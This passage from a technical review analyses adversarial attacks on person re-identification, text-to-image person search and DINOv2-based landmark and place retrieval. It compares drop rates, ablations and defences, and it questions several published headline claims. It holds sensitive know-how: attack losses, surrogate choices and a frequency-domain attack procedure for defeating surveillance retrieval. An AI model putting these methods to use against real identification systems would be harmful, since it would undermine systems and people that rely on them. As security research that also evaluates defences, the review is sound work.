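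The generator's objective adds the five token losses to a loss of the same form on the embedding of an ordinary re-ID surrogate. Each loss pushes the adversarial query away from the clean query and pulls it towards a distant image. This is similar to the furthest-negative attack of Bouniot and colleagues, but that attack pushes the query away from another photograph of the same person. Using the clean query instead means this stage needs no identity labels.

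This stage does not use the text encoder, because the loss compares tokens before they are put into a sentence. Text affects the attack only through what the five networks learned earlier. In effect, AP-Attack moves the query in five learned representations of one image embedding, as well as in the re-ID surrogate's embedding.

### Transfer results and the 22.9-point gain

The re-ID surrogate is IDE, the plain ResNet-50 model, trained on DukeMTMC. The generator is also trained on DukeMTMC images, with ε = 8. The table gives the average mAP and drop rates for three tests, alongside results for the strongest competing method that Bian and colleagues included and, where comparable, for MTGA.

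| New to the attack | Clean mAP | AP-Attack, mAP | AP-Attack, drop | Strongest rival included | MTGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset (3 IDE victims) | 56.6 | 5.7 | 89.9% | 93.5% (Yang and colleagues) | – |
| Architecture (8 victims) | 65.0 | 6.9 | 89.4% | 73.1% (mis-ranking) | 88.2% |
| Both (8 victims) | 76.7 | 21.2 | 72.4% | 49.5% (PDCL-Attack) | 69.6% |

When only the dataset changes, the universal pattern of Yang and colleagues does more damage than AP-Attack, although its training also uses a second dataset. MTGA's published average for this setting covers three architectures, so it can't go in the table. However, MTGA and AP-Attack were both tested on an IDE model trained on Market-1501, where AP-Attack reduces mAP to 7.6 and MTGA reduces it to 10.8.

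Bian and colleagues report in the published abstract that AP-Attack beats previous methods by 22.9% when both the model and the dataset are new. This is the difference in percentage points between AP-Attack (72.4%) and PDCL-Attack (49.5%), which also uses CLIP but was designed for classifiers. The comparison omits MTGA, which the same group had posted in September 2024. AP-Attack's gain over MTGA's 69.6% is 2.8 points. The eight victims appear to be the same in both papers, since their names and clean mAP (to one decimal place) match, and both attacks use ε = 8.

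Even this smaller gain depends on the wording of the sentence. In their supplement, Bian and colleagues compare six versions, with drop rates on these victims ranging from 69.2% to 72.4% and averaging 70.6%. The headline result uses the best one. A version that differs only in its ending, with the item held in the hand or over the shoulder instead of carried, scores 69.6%, the same as MTGA. Choosing the wording by its score on the test victims makes the best result look slightly better than an attacker could expect on new victims, and without repeated runs it is hard to tell a real effect of wording from chance.

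AP-Attack's clearer advantage is its cost:

| | AP-Attack | MTGA |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | IDE and a CLIP-based re-ID model | IDE, PCB and a ViT |
| Datasets for training the generator | DukeMTMC | DukeMTMC, CUHK03, MSMT17 |
| Training time | 5.2 hours | 11.2 hours |
| Drop rate, new model and dataset | 72.4% | 69.6% |

Both papers report 4.0 hours for their baseline, so the hardware was probably similar. AP-Attack's 5.2 hours cover both of its stages but not the training of CLIP, which the attacker uses pretrained. Bian and colleagues did not test AP-Attack in the cross-test setting, where both the model and the dataset are new. MTGA's drop rate in that setting is 51.3%.

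### How much of the gain comes from CLIP

The ablation starts with a generator trained only against IDE and adds one type of CLIP loss at a time. The last three rows are alternatives and do not build on one another.

| Loss | Average mAP | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|
| IDE embedding only | 45.8 | 40.3% |
| With CLIP's image embedding | 27.9 | 63.6% |
| With the embedding of the whole sentence | 25.9 | 66.2% |
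| With the five tokens | 21.2 | 72.4% |

Most of the improvement, 23.3 points, comes from adding CLIP's image embedding. Replacing that embedding with the five tokens adds another 8.8 points. Plain displacement trained on all of MTGA's models and datasets, without meta-learning, reached 64.0% on the same victims. One CLIP-based encoder therefore helped about as much as two extra re-ID models and two extra datasets. This is the best evidence in re-ID for using a broadly trained surrogate.

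The evidence is weaker than it looks because Bian and colleagues used CLIP-ReID, a version of CLIP already trained for re-ID on DukeMTMC, rather than the public CLIP. Adding it gives the attack a second re-ID surrogate with a different architecture, a vision transformer, which could help even if CLIP's pre-training on 400 million image-text pairs contributed nothing. Replacing CLIP-ReID with a transformer of the same size that started from ImageNet weights would show how much the broad training adds. An attack with the unmodified CLIP would show whether the attack needs the re-ID training.

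The benefit of five tokens is also hard to interpret. With tokens for upper and lower clothing only, the drop rate was 60.8%, slightly below the result for CLIP's plain image embedding. A third token raised it to between 62.0% and 63.1%, and the two four-token sets that Bian and colleagues tried reached 64.4% and 67.2%. But the token losses are added together, so every extra token also gives CLIP more weight relative to IDE. Giving the image-embedding loss five times its weight would be a simple control.

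AP-Attack also did more damage than MTGA on three victims unlike the usual re-ID networks. The scores are mAP:

| Victim | Clean | MTGA | AP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS (trained partly without labels) | 92.2 | 15.9 | 12.1 |
| PGFA (uses body position) | 37.3 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| CLIP-ReID, trained on Market-1501 | 89.6 | 46.8 | 32.7 |

The largest difference by far is on CLIP-ReID, the only victim that starts from the same CLIP weights as the surrogate. This is consistent with the DINOv2 result, where the surrogate's closeness to the victim mattered more than its breadth. CLIP-ReID still kept over a third of its score.

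On a version of DukeMTMC in which objects partly hide every query person, AP-Attack's drop rate on new architectures was 81.1%, compared with 72.2% for mis-ranking. Bian and colleagues also photographed 50 pedestrians and added them to Market-1501. The attack cut mAP there from 74.7 to 32.4, a drop of 57%, compared with 74% on the ordinary Market-1501 queries for BOT, the ResNet model they appear to have used. The generator took 8.9 milliseconds per image on an old graphics card, which is fast enough for live video.

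The attack works less well on clothes with a distinctive texture. In the failures Bian and colleagues show, the wrong people it retrieves wear similar patterns in other colours. The five blanks are for garments and accessories, and the perturbation seems to change colour more readily than pattern.

### Surrogates that take several kinds of image

A surrogate can also accept several kinds of image. Some surveillance systems use infrared pictures as well as colour photographs, and an attacker may not know which kinds the victim combines or compares. The Modality Unified Attack (2025) trains perturbation generators on a re-ID model that takes several kinds of image, with a loss that disrupts the features of all of them together. Its mean drop rates across four groups of tests were 55.9%, 24.4%, 49.0% and 62.7%, so transfer was still uneven. These figures can't be compared with AP-Attack's because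 the tasks and victims are different.

### Text-to-image person search

In text-to-image person search, the user types a description and the system ranks photographs of people. *R²TUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attacks these systems by perturbing a photograph. Because the query is text, the perturbed image is in the gallery, as in the attacks of Bai and colleagues. The untargeted attack aims to stop the photograph from matching its own description, while the targeted attack aims to make it match a false description the attacker wrote.

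The generator takes both the photograph and the false description and merges them gradually over several layers. Its losses push the image away from the true text and pull it towards the false one. The method also replaces the usual clipping of the perturbation. Ordinary clipping has zero gradient once a value passes the limit ε, so training can't correct that value. R²TUA uses a smooth function instead:

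C(x) = ε x / (ε²ⁿ + x²ⁿ)^(1/(2n))

With n = 10, a value of half the limit passes through almost unchanged. A value at the limit becomes 0.966ε, and the slope there is about 0.48. At twice the limit the slope is below one millionth, so the function mainly helps with values close to the limit.

*R2TUA* tests this on RaSa, a text-to-image retrieval model, using the CUHK-PEDES dataset. With ordinary clipping, the correct match came first in 2.21% of searches after the untargeted attack, and the false match came first in 79.54% after the targeted one. The smooth function strengthened both attacks, changing these figures to 0.11% and 89.43%. These are probably white-box results.

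Wang, Lu and colleagues trained the attack on APTM, another text-to-image model, and tested it on a RaSa model trained with random noise. The untargeted attack lowered rank-1 from 75.82 to 21.82, a relative drop of 71%, while the targeted attack succeeded for only 24.76% of searches. Evidently, stopping a photograph from matching its own description transfers much better than making it match a chosen one. Retraining RaSa on images perturbed by R²TUA raised rank-1 under the untargeted attack to 54.21 and cut the targeted success rate to 1.30%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

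## Side-by-side tests on eight unseen re-identification models

Drop rates from different re-ID papers are hard to compare because the papers use different surrogates, victims and perturbation budgets. In the paper that introduced MTGA, Bian and colleagues ran the same tests on nine attacks. They retrained eight earlier attacks on one surrogate, IDE, a plain ResNet-50 model trained on DukeMTMC, and set ε = 8 for all of them.

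Three of the nine attacks were designed for re-ID: the mis-ranking generator of Wang and colleagues, the smoothed universal pattern MUAP of Ding and colleagues, and the universal pattern of Yang and colleagues. Five others (GAP, CDA, LTP, BIA and PDCL-Attack) are perturbation generators designed for classifiers. The ninth, MTGA, trains on three models and three datasets instead of one of each.

All the scores, including those for the rival attacks, come from MTGA's designers. The later AP-Attack paper, by Bian and colleagues, prints the same scores for the rival attacks on new architectures, so the two papers aren't independent tests.

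### The six settings

The settings combine a new victim architecture, a new dataset, and queries from a dataset the victim was not trained on (cross-test).

| Setting | Queries | Victim architectures | Victims' training data | Clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-dataset | Market-1501 | IDE, PCB, ViT | Market-1501 | 77.6 |
| Cross-dataset, cross-test | VIPeR | IDE, PCB, ViT | Market-1501 | 38.0 |
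| Cross-model | DukeMTMC | Eight others | DukeMTMC | 65.0 |
| Cross-model, cross-test | DukeMTMC | Eight others | Market-1501 | 21.6 |
| Cross-model, cross-dataset | Market-1501 | Eight others | Market-1501 | 76.7 |
| All three | VIPeR | Eight others | Market-1501 | 38.0 |

MTGA's surrogate models use the IDE, PCB and ViT architectures. The retrained competing methods learned only from IDE, so Bian and colleagues tested them only on IDE in the first two settings.

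The eight other victims are BOT (a ResNet), LSRO (a DenseNet), MuDeep (based on Inception-v3), AlignedReID and MGN (which compare parts of the body), HACNN (a convolutional network with attention), and TransReID and PAT (vision transformers). Some are closely related to the surrogates. BOT is a ResNet, like the surrogate IDE, and TransReID comes from the same paper as MTGA's ViT surrogate.

### Drop rates and what lowers them

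When both the model and the dataset are new, the mis-ranking generator leaves the eight victim models with mAP scores of 46.3, 36.7, 11.9, 47.5, 46.7, 27.0, 65.2 and 63.4, an average of 43.1. Their clean average is 76.7, so the drop rate is (76.7 − 43.1) / 76.7 = 43.8%.

The next table gives drop rates for five of the attacks. The first two rows cover only IDE, the one victim model there that all the attacks were tested on, and are calculated from its published mAP scores.

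| Setting | Mis-ranking | MUAP | GAP | PDCL-Attack | MTGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-dataset (IDE only) | 64.4% | 74.4% | 86.2% | 90.2% | 85.7% |
| Cross-dataset, cross-test (IDE only) | 52.7% | 60.3% | 57.7% | 63.0% | 65.3% |
| Cross-model | 73.1% | 69.4% | 63.3% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
| Cross-model, cross-test | 37.0% | 40.3% | 38.7% | 50.2% | 59.7% |
| Cross-model, cross-dataset | 43.8% | 48.1% | 32.7% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
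| All three | 35.5% | 40.0% | 24.1% | 36.2% | 51.3% |

The mis-ranking generator's drop rate falls from 73.1% with a new model to 43.8% with a new model and dataset, and to 35.5% when the queries are also new to the victim model. MTGA's drop rates in the same three settings are 88.2%, 69.6% and 51.3%.

The last step, from Market-1501 queries to VIPeR queries, needs careful comparison because the same eight models have a clean mAP of 76.7 on Market-1501 but only 38.0 on VIPeR. The mis-ranking generator's 35.5% relative drop on VIPeR is therefore a loss of 13.5 points, compared with 33.6 points on Market-1501. MTGA lowers mAP by 19.5 points on VIPeR and 53.4 on Market-1501.

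The gallery also shrinks, from 19,732 images to at most 632, which can lower the drop rate even if the queries move just as far. So some of the decline may come from the smaller gallery rather than weaker transfer. Adding Market-1501 pedestrians to the VIPeR gallery as distractors would show how much, but the paper has no such test.

The two cross-model settings without a new dataset differ only in the victims' training data. Both use DukeMTMC queries, and the generator has no access to the victim, so the perturbed photographs should be identical. After the mis-ranking attack, mAP is 17.5 for victims trained on DukeMTMC and 13.6 for those trained on Market-1501. The Market-1501 group has a lower drop rate (37.0% against 73.1%) because its clean mAP was just 21.6, so a low drop rate in a cross-test setting doesn't mean that the system still works.

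### Do ranking losses transfer best?

When only the dataset changes, the mis-ranking generator is the weakest of the nine attacks on IDE. It leaves mAP at 26.9, compared with 10.4 for GAP, a generic generator with a loss designed for classifiers. The AP-Attack paper extends this test to three datasets, and GAP is the stronger attack on each. GAP's drop rate in that test is 87.5%, compared with 68.7% for mis-ranking.

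These results don't fit Bian and colleagues' view that GAP, CDA, LTP and BIA score moderately because classification losses suit re-ID badly. The supplement to the AP-Attack paper, where they describe how they retrained these rivals, also complicates that explanation. LTP and BIA disturb a layer of features inside the network rather than attacking class predictions, and the last feature layer transferred best in re-ID. When the model and dataset are both new, LTP and BIA reach drop rates of only 25.3% and 21.9%, below GAP (32.7%) and CDA (30.0%).

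Mis-ranking overtakes GAP when the architecture changes along with the dataset, lowering average mAP to 43.1 compared with 51.6 for GAP. The two attacks are level (46.1 and 46.3) on BOT, the victim most like the surrogate, but mis-ranking is ahead by 17 points on LSRO. GAP is still slightly stronger in the cross-model, cross-test setting.

GAP seems to exploit features particular to IDE's architecture, which makes it effective on another IDE but much less effective on other architectures. Mis-ranking is less effective than GAP on another IDE but more effective on the other architectures. The ranking loss may not be the reason, because the two attacks also differ in their generators and discriminators. MTGA's ablation starts from a plain displacement loss, with a generator and discriminator modelled on those of Wang and colleagues. Trained on the same single surrogate, that baseline reaches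 40.2% with a new model and dataset, which is 3.6 points below mis-ranking and 7.5 above GAP. Most of mis-ranking's lead over GAP could therefore come from parts of the system other than the ranking loss.

PDCL-Attack, which uses CLIP to guide its generator and has no ranking loss, does better than mis-ranking in five of the six settings. It might have done better still with its own learned text prompts, but Bian and colleagues gave it prompts from CLIP-ReID instead.

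### Giving every attack the same models and datasets

MTGA's lead over the retrained rivals reflects both its method and its extra training material, so Bian and colleagues trained the three re-ID attacks again on all of MTGA's surrogates and datasets. This cut MTGA's lead over the best rival from 20 points to 7.6 with a new model and dataset, and from 11.3 points to 7.6 when the queries were also foreign.

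The table shows all six settings. "Displacement" is MTGA's loss trained without meta-learning. Here the first two rows average over IDE, PCB and ViT.

| Setting | Mis-ranking | MUAP | Displacement | MTGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-dataset | 56.1% | 64.7% | 62.5% | 67.9% |
| Cross-dataset, cross-test | 36.2% | 40.2% | 40.3% | 44.7% |
| Cross-model | 85.2% | 74.6% | 85.5% | 88.2% |
| Cross-model, cross-test | 52.3% | 54.4% | 55.1% | 59.7% |
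| Cross-model, cross-dataset | 59.1% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 69.6% |
| All three | 43.7% | 38.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

Displacement beats mis-ranking in every row, by 0.3 to 6.4 points, and loses to MUAP only in the cross-dataset row. This is the closest thing in re-ID to a controlled comparison of losses, although the mis-ranking attack also includes a class-based term and an image-quality term, and the displacement version may have kept MTGA's random erasing and mixed statistics. Still, the results give no sign that a ranking-based loss transfers better than one that only pushes the query away from its clean position.

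MTGA itself adds 2.7 to 5.6 points to displacement. The gain is smallest in the cross-model setting, where displacement already removes 85.5% of mAP, leaving little to gain.

Adding surrogate models doesn't help against every victim. With IDE as its only surrogate, the universal pattern of Yang and colleagues cut the mAP of an IDE trained on Market-1501 from 75.5 to 4.2, the best result of any attack on that victim. With three surrogates, it cut mAP only to 20.2. On new architectures, however, using three surrogates raised the pattern's drop rate from 22.3% to 46.9%. A single pattern that has to work on three networks is evidently a compromise, and an attacker who already knows the victim's architecture does better using that architecture as the only surrogate.

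MTGA makes a similar trade-off. It leaves the same IDE at 10.8, making it less effective there than GAP, LTP, PDCL-Attack and the single-surrogate pattern. The averages over several victims support Bian and colleagues' claim that MTGA does much better than the other methods in every scenario, but the result for IDE when only the dataset changes does not.

The comparison also understates what Yang and colleagues' full attack can do. Bian and colleagues left out its colour change so that all the attacks would add a perturbation under the same budget. In the original tests, the colour change transferred better from IDE to PCB than the additive perturbation did.

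Perturbations with the same budget can differ in visibility. Bian and colleagues measured structural similarity between clean and perturbed DukeMTMC images, where 1 means identical. Mis-ranking scored 0.951, MUAP 0.948, MTGA 0.935 and the pattern of Yang and colleagues 0.838. MTGA's extra damage therefore comes with slightly more visible changes than mis-ranking or MUAP produces.

### Convolutional and transformer victims

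Results differ widely among the eight victims, which an average does not show. The next table gives mAP for each victim with a new model and dataset, and the victim's drop rate in brackets.

| Victim | Clean | Mis-ranking, one surrogate | Mis-ranking, all material | MTGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuDeep | 49.9 | 11.9 (76%) | 11.2 (78%) | 6.2 (88%) |
| HACNN | 75.2 | 27.0 (64%) | 18.1 (76%) | 11.5 (85%) |
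| LSRO | 77.2 | 36.7 (52%) | 23.0 (70%) | 14.2 (82%) |
| BOT | 85.4 | 46.3 (46%) | 33.9 (60%) | 24.3 (72%) |
| MGN | 82.1 | 46.7 (43%) | 32.3 (61%) | 24.0 (71%) |
| AlignedReID | 79.1 | 47.5 (40%) | 36.5 (54%) | 27.7 (65%) |
| TransReID | 86.6 | 65.2 (25%) | 47.6 (45%) | 37.9 (56%) |
| PAT | 78.4 | 63.4 (19%) | 48.6 (38%) | 40.5 (52% kept, 48% lost) |

The two transformers lose the least under all three attacks. With one surrogate, mis-ranking cuts average mAP by 52% for the six convolutional networks but only 22% for the transformers. Clean accuracy can't explain the gap, since PAT and HACNN have similar clean scores, yet PAT keeps 81% of its mAP under this attack and HACNN 36%. Bian and colleagues group PAT, HACNN and TransReID together as attention-based models, but HACNN applies its attention inside a convolutional network and behaves like the other convolutional victims.

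The attacks may hurt transformers less because the surrogate, IDE, is itself convolutional. That seems to explain only part of the gap, since adding a ViT to the surrogates narrows it but doesn't close it. With all of MTGA's training material, mis-ranking removes 65% of the convolutional networks' mAP and 42% of the transformers', while MTGA removes 76% and 52%.

The cross-dataset setting is a stronger test because the victims have exactly the same architectures as the surrogates. MTGA lowers mAP by 86% for IDE, 64% for PCB and 56% for the ViT. The ViT also loses the least under the other attacks trained on all three models, so an unfamiliar architecture is not the whole explanation. The ViT may be harder to attack, or a generator trained against all three models may improve mostly against the easiest one. Training a generator on the ViT alone would separate these possibilities.

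Transformers vary in how well they resist attack, however. PASS is a vision transformer, as is most likely the CLIP-ReID version that Bian and colleagues tested. MTGA lowers CLIP-ReID's mAP from 89.6 to 46.8, and PASS's from 92.2 to 15.9. Rank-1 falls from 95.5% to 53.7% for CLIP-ReID and from 96.3% to 16.4% for PASS. PASS has the highest clean mAP of the eight victims in the table, but it loses a larger share of it than six of the others.

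### Transfer to defended models

Bian and colleagues also tested three defences on Market-1501, measuring the results in mAP. One is a ResNet trained on adversarial images. The other two alter each query before a BOT model receives it, one randomly and the other by JPEG compression.

| Attack | BOT, undefended | Adversarially trained ResNet | Random changes | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 69.6 | 84.6 | 83.8 |
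| Yang and colleagues' pattern | 26.3 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 57.9 |
| Mis-ranking | 46.3 | 56.1 | 43.3 | 51.2 |
| MUAP | 42.9 | 53.6 | 48.5 | 57.4 |
| MTGA | 24.3 | 40.3 | 26.3 | 31.8 |

Altering the query undoes most of the damage from the universal pattern of Yang and colleagues but does little against MTGA. Adversarial training protects best, but it lowers clean mAP by about 16 points, and MTGA still removes 42% of what remains. AP-Attack does slightly more damage than MTGA on average across the three defences. None of the attacks was adapted to the defences.

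### Tests from other groups

No other group appears to have repeated the six-setting comparison, but three papers from 2025 and 2026 test parts of it.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* introduces ResPA, which optimises each query separately on a surrogate. Such attacks can end at a sharp peak in the loss, where the perturbation works on the surrogate but produces a much lower loss on a slightly different model. ResPA searches instead for a broad region of high loss. At each step it subtracts a running average of past gradients from the current gradient, uses the difference to pick a nearby test point, and raises the loss both there and around the current image.

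The re-ID test uses a ResNet-50 surrogate and four other networks, all on Market-1501, so only the model is unseen. The loss relies on predicted identities. The perturbation budget is apparently the paper's general value of ε = 16, twice what Bian and colleagues used.

| Victim | Type | Clean mAP | ResPA, mAP | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 73.62 | 11.12 | 85% |
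| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 72.57 | 15.95 | 78% |
| Swin | Transformer | 78.90 | 25.67 | 67% |
| Swin V2 | Transformer | 77.67 | 22.33 | 71% |

The transformers again lose less, this time in tests by a different research group using a different attack and different victim models. The gap is smaller than in the mis-ranking results, perhaps because of the larger budget. The test also shows that attacks using a class-based loss can transfer well between architectures, but it doesn't compare them with attacks using a ranking or displacement loss.

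These results come from ResPA's own designers, and its lead is small. Average mAP is 18.77 under ResPA and 19.20 under TPA, the closest rival. The printed average for GRA, another rival, is 20.81, but its four mAP scores actually average 24.67.

Sattar, Bukhari and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial AI through Frequency-Domain Imperceptible Attack on Person Re-Identification*, change the query's frequencies instead of its pixels. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across an image, and high frequencies describe edges and fine texture. In the simplest of five versions, the attack proceeds as follows:

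1. Compute the gradient of a triplet loss with respect to the query's pixels.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to both the query and the gradient.
3. Move each of the query's frequency coefficients by ε, in the direction given by the sign of the transformed gradient.
4. Convert the result back into an image and clip it to the valid range.

Other versions alter only certain wavelet bands, the phase, the lowest frequencies or randomly chosen blocks of frequencies. Because ε limits how much each coefficient can change, rather than each pixel, its values aren't comparable with the budgets of other attacks.

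With full access to a ResNet-50 on Market-1501, the Fourier version of the attack cut rank-1 accuracy from 91.42% to 7.36%. Sattar and colleagues then tested queries made on ResNet-50 against a DenseNet and HRNet, another convolutional network. The queries worsened retrieval on both, but less than in the white-box tests, and they call the black-box performance "comparatively limited". The attack reverses the triplet loss, so here too a ranking-based loss was not enough for strong transfer.

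The most independent evidence on losses comes from *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, a defence paper that tests two attacks by Bouniot and colleagues. The furthest-negative attack pulls the query towards the wrong person furthest away, while the self-metric attack only displaces it. The surrogates are six ordinary models, and the victims are adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and APNet, a network with several levels of attention. The budget is ε = 8.

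When the attacker has full access to a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training on Market-1501, the furthest-negative attack lowers mAP from 67.20 to 28.38, while the self-metric attack lowers it to 45.38. When the queries come from an ordinary ResNet-50 instead, mAP is 64.01 and 65.09 respectively, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to about 1. Across both datasets, both victim models and both kinds of adversarial training, the furthest-negative attack does more damage in 47 of 48 comparisons with transferred queries, but never by more than 1.8 points.

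The ranking information therefore gives a consistent but very small benefit in transfer. The test covers only defended models, which lose little to any transferred attack, so the benefit could be larger on undefended ones. The paper reports the best of three runs for each experiment, which probably makes the defended models look somewhat stronger than they typically are.

The choice of surrogate matters more than the choice between these two losses. Under the furthest-negative attack, queries made on a ViT lower the same ResNet-50's mAP to 60.54, which is lower than with queries from any of the five convolutional surrogates, including the ordinary ResNet-50. The ViT is also the most damaging surrogate for every other victim in the test. Bian and colleagues found that attacks made on a convolutional network transferred poorly to transformers. Transfer from transformers to convolutional networks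 may be easier, at least against adversarially trained victims.

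## Landmark and place retrieval with foundation-model backbones

The landmark models that Li and colleagues attacked in 2018 were convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on photographs of buildings. Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network that one organisation trains on a broad collection of images and releases for others to build on. DINOv2 is a common choice for landmark search and place recognition. Its weights are public, so an attacker can compute a perturbation on the same backbone that many systems contain.

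### From convolutional networks to DINOv2

DINOv2 is a vision transformer that cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each patch, plus one for the whole image. Its training is self-supervised, so it needs no labels. A student network receives one version of an image, with some patches hidden, and learns to match what a teacher network computes from another version. The model comes in four sizes, and the three smaller ones were trained partly to match the outputs of the largest.

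NetVLAD, an older place-recognition model, groups the local features of a convolutional network into clusters and summarises each cluster. As Kira and colleagues describe, the recent models SALAD, BoQ and SuperVLAD also have a learned summary layer, but they apply it to DINOv2's patch vectors. Li and Shang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, report clean rank-1 scores of 35.1 for NetVLAD, 64.0 for the later convolutional model MixVPR, and 75.0 for SALAD on the hardest of their three test sets.

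Landmark search has also improved. On revisited Oxford under the Medium protocol, a fine-tuned ResNet101 with GeM pooling has an mAP of 64.7. The smallest DINOv2 model reaches 67.3, apparently without landmark fine-tuning.

In the 2018 landmark tests, a surrogate with the victim's public ImageNet weights did more damage than any other network, which suggested that shared weights help an attacker. Some systems use the released DINOv2 backbone unchanged, so a surrogate can have exactly the same backbone weights as the victim.

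### An attack that needs only the backbone

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, assume that the attacker has the backbone but doesn't know what the system uses it for. Their objective is a displacement loss. With z₀ for the clean image's features, z for the perturbed image's and μ for the average over many images, the attack minimises

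cos( z − μ, z₀ − μ )

Subtracting μ matters because some of these models have features that cluster around a point far from the origin, so even unrelated images can have a high cosine similarity. The gain is small for DINOv2. In a classification test, the attack reduced accuracy to 0.4% without the subtraction and to 0.2% with it.

The printed algorithm starts from the clean image, where this loss has the same zero gradient as ODFA's.

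Pulfer and colleagues limit the perturbation by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the average squared change to a pixel value (MSE):

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The attack's PSNR limit is 40 dB, which corresponds to an MSE of 6.5 and a typical change of about 2.55 per value on the 0–255 scale. The attack also has a budget of ε = 8, but changing every value by 8 would give a PSNR of only 30 dB, so the 40 dB limit is much stricter. The table shows mAP on revisited Oxford.

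| DINOv2 model | Parameters | Medium, clean | Medium, attacked | Drop rate | Hard, clean | Hard, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 67.3 | 1.1 | 98% | 41.4 | 0.5 |
| ViT-B | 85 million | 71.7 | 2.0 | 97% | 49.4 | 0.8 |
| ViT-L | 303 million | 74.4 | 1.9 | 97% | 53.1 | 1.3 |
| ViT-G | 1.1 billion | 72.9 | 7.5 | 90% | 52.3 | 4.2 |

These results are white-box because the attacker computes each perturbation on the same backbone that ranks the gallery. However, the attack uses no gallery images, so it works on unseen galleries.

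Only the largest model, ViT-G, keeps a noticeable part of its score under attack. Pulfer and colleagues suggest that smaller models are easier to attack because their embeddings have fewer dimensions, but ViT-L does no better than ViT-B here. The attack takes 50 steps on every model, and more steps might narrow the gap between ViT-G and the smaller models.

### Does the attack carry over to other backbones?

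Pulfer and colleagues tested transfer among 18 backbones on classification and segmentation, but not retrieval. At 40 dB, most attacks did little damage to other models. Attacks were more likely to transfer between two sizes of the same model family, but not consistently.

The tight limit explains part of this. A second test set the limit at 32 dB, a typical change of about 6.4, and used iBOT, a self-supervised transformer, as the surrogate. The table gives classification accuracy for three other models of the same size. The clean scores come from another test in the paper.

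| Attack on iBOT | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.5 |
| PGD | 75.1 | 49.5 | 85.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 50.5 | 38.3 | 80.0 |
| SIA | 17.9 | 13.5 | 39.2 |

All three attacks minimise the same displacement loss. MI-FGSM adds momentum to PGD's small steps. SIA makes several copies of the image, resizes, flips or rotates random blocks of each, and averages the gradients. SIA lowers DINOv2's accuracy by 51 points, compared with 5 for PGD, so how the attacker optimises the loss strongly affects transfer.

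DINOv2 is the hardest of the three to fool with attacks made on iBOT. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) found something similar for detectors of AI-generated images. Attacks made on other backbones fooled a DINOv2 detector only 8% to 10% of the time, while attacks made on DINOv2 fooled a CLIP detector 31% of the time and a detector based on Swin, another transformer, 28% of the time.

Similar training isn't enough for strong transfer either. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, perturbed gallery photographs so that a text search would miss them. The right photograph lost first place in 98.9% of searches on the CLIP transformer they used to compute the attack, but in 8.6% when they tested the same kind of attack on a version of CLIP with a convolutional network.

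### Fine-tuning the shared backbone

A retrieval developer may also retrain the public backbone before using it. Pulfer and colleagues tested whether attacks survive this on ImageNet classification, by computing perturbations on the released DINOv2 and submitting the perturbed images to retrained versions. Accuracy on these images was 0.2% with the backbone unchanged and 10.4% with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. After full fine-tuning of all the weights, accuracy was 92.4%, so the attack had lost almost all of its effect.

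Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, reach a more worrying conclusion. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones, using four datasets and four ways of fine-tuning. A displacement attack on the backbone alone was more effective than a strong black-box attack that repeatedly queries the victim, and nearly as effective as white-box attacks. Their backbones are older than DINOv2, and some of their fine-tuning methods retrain only part of the network, which may explain some of the difference.

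A robotics example also suggests that shared weights help attacks transfer. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) places a visible patch in the view of OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. It reports that the robot completes 68.75% of its tasks without an attack. The completion rate falls to between 33% and 41% with patches made on a model that has the same visual encoder, and to between 44% and 45% with patches made on a model that shares only the language component.

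These experiments suggest that an attack on the public DINOv2 would work well against a landmark system that keeps the backbone frozen, and less well the more the developer has retrained it. However, none of them measures retrieval from photographs.

### Ranking attacks on place recognition

Kira and colleagues attack complete place recognition models, including the summary layer. Their attacker has the model's weights and the embeddings of the whole gallery, and changes only the query. The attack raises the score

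s = m + (distance to the nearest true match) − (distance to the nearest wrong image)

where m is a margin of 0.1 and the wrong images are the five that were closest to the clean query. Suppose the nearest true match is 0.6 away and the nearest wrong image 0.9. The score is then 0.1 + 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.2. If the attack changes the distances to 0.95 and 0.8, the score is 0.25. Any score above m means that a wrong image ranks first.

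Robust training usually uses max(0, s), which is zero for the clean query in this example and so gives the attacker no gradient. Kira and colleagues therefore use s itself.

The score targets rank-1, so an attack can succeed with the true matches in second and third place. That would not be enough for Wang and colleagues' mis-ranking loss. Rank-1 is a sensible target here because a robot may act on the first result.

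Since the original models return almost no correct first results even at ε = 1, Kira and colleagues hardened both with anchored rank-adversarial fine-tuning (ARAFT), which combines three losses:

- the model's original training loss on clean images;
- a ranking loss that penalises an attacked query when its most distant true match ranks below nearby wrong images;
- an anchor, which keeps the attacked query's embedding close to the one that the original model gives the clean query.

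The anchor directly opposes displacement. The table shows rank-1 for BoQ before and after this training. The scores under attack use at most 1,000 queries per gallery.

| Gallery | Original, clean | Original, ε = 2 | ARAFT, clean | ARAFT, ε = 2 | ARAFT, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSLS | 74.5 | 0.0 | 65.1 | 45.5 | 21.7 |
| Pitts30k | 93.7 | 0.0 | 91.3 | 78.8 | 54.0 |
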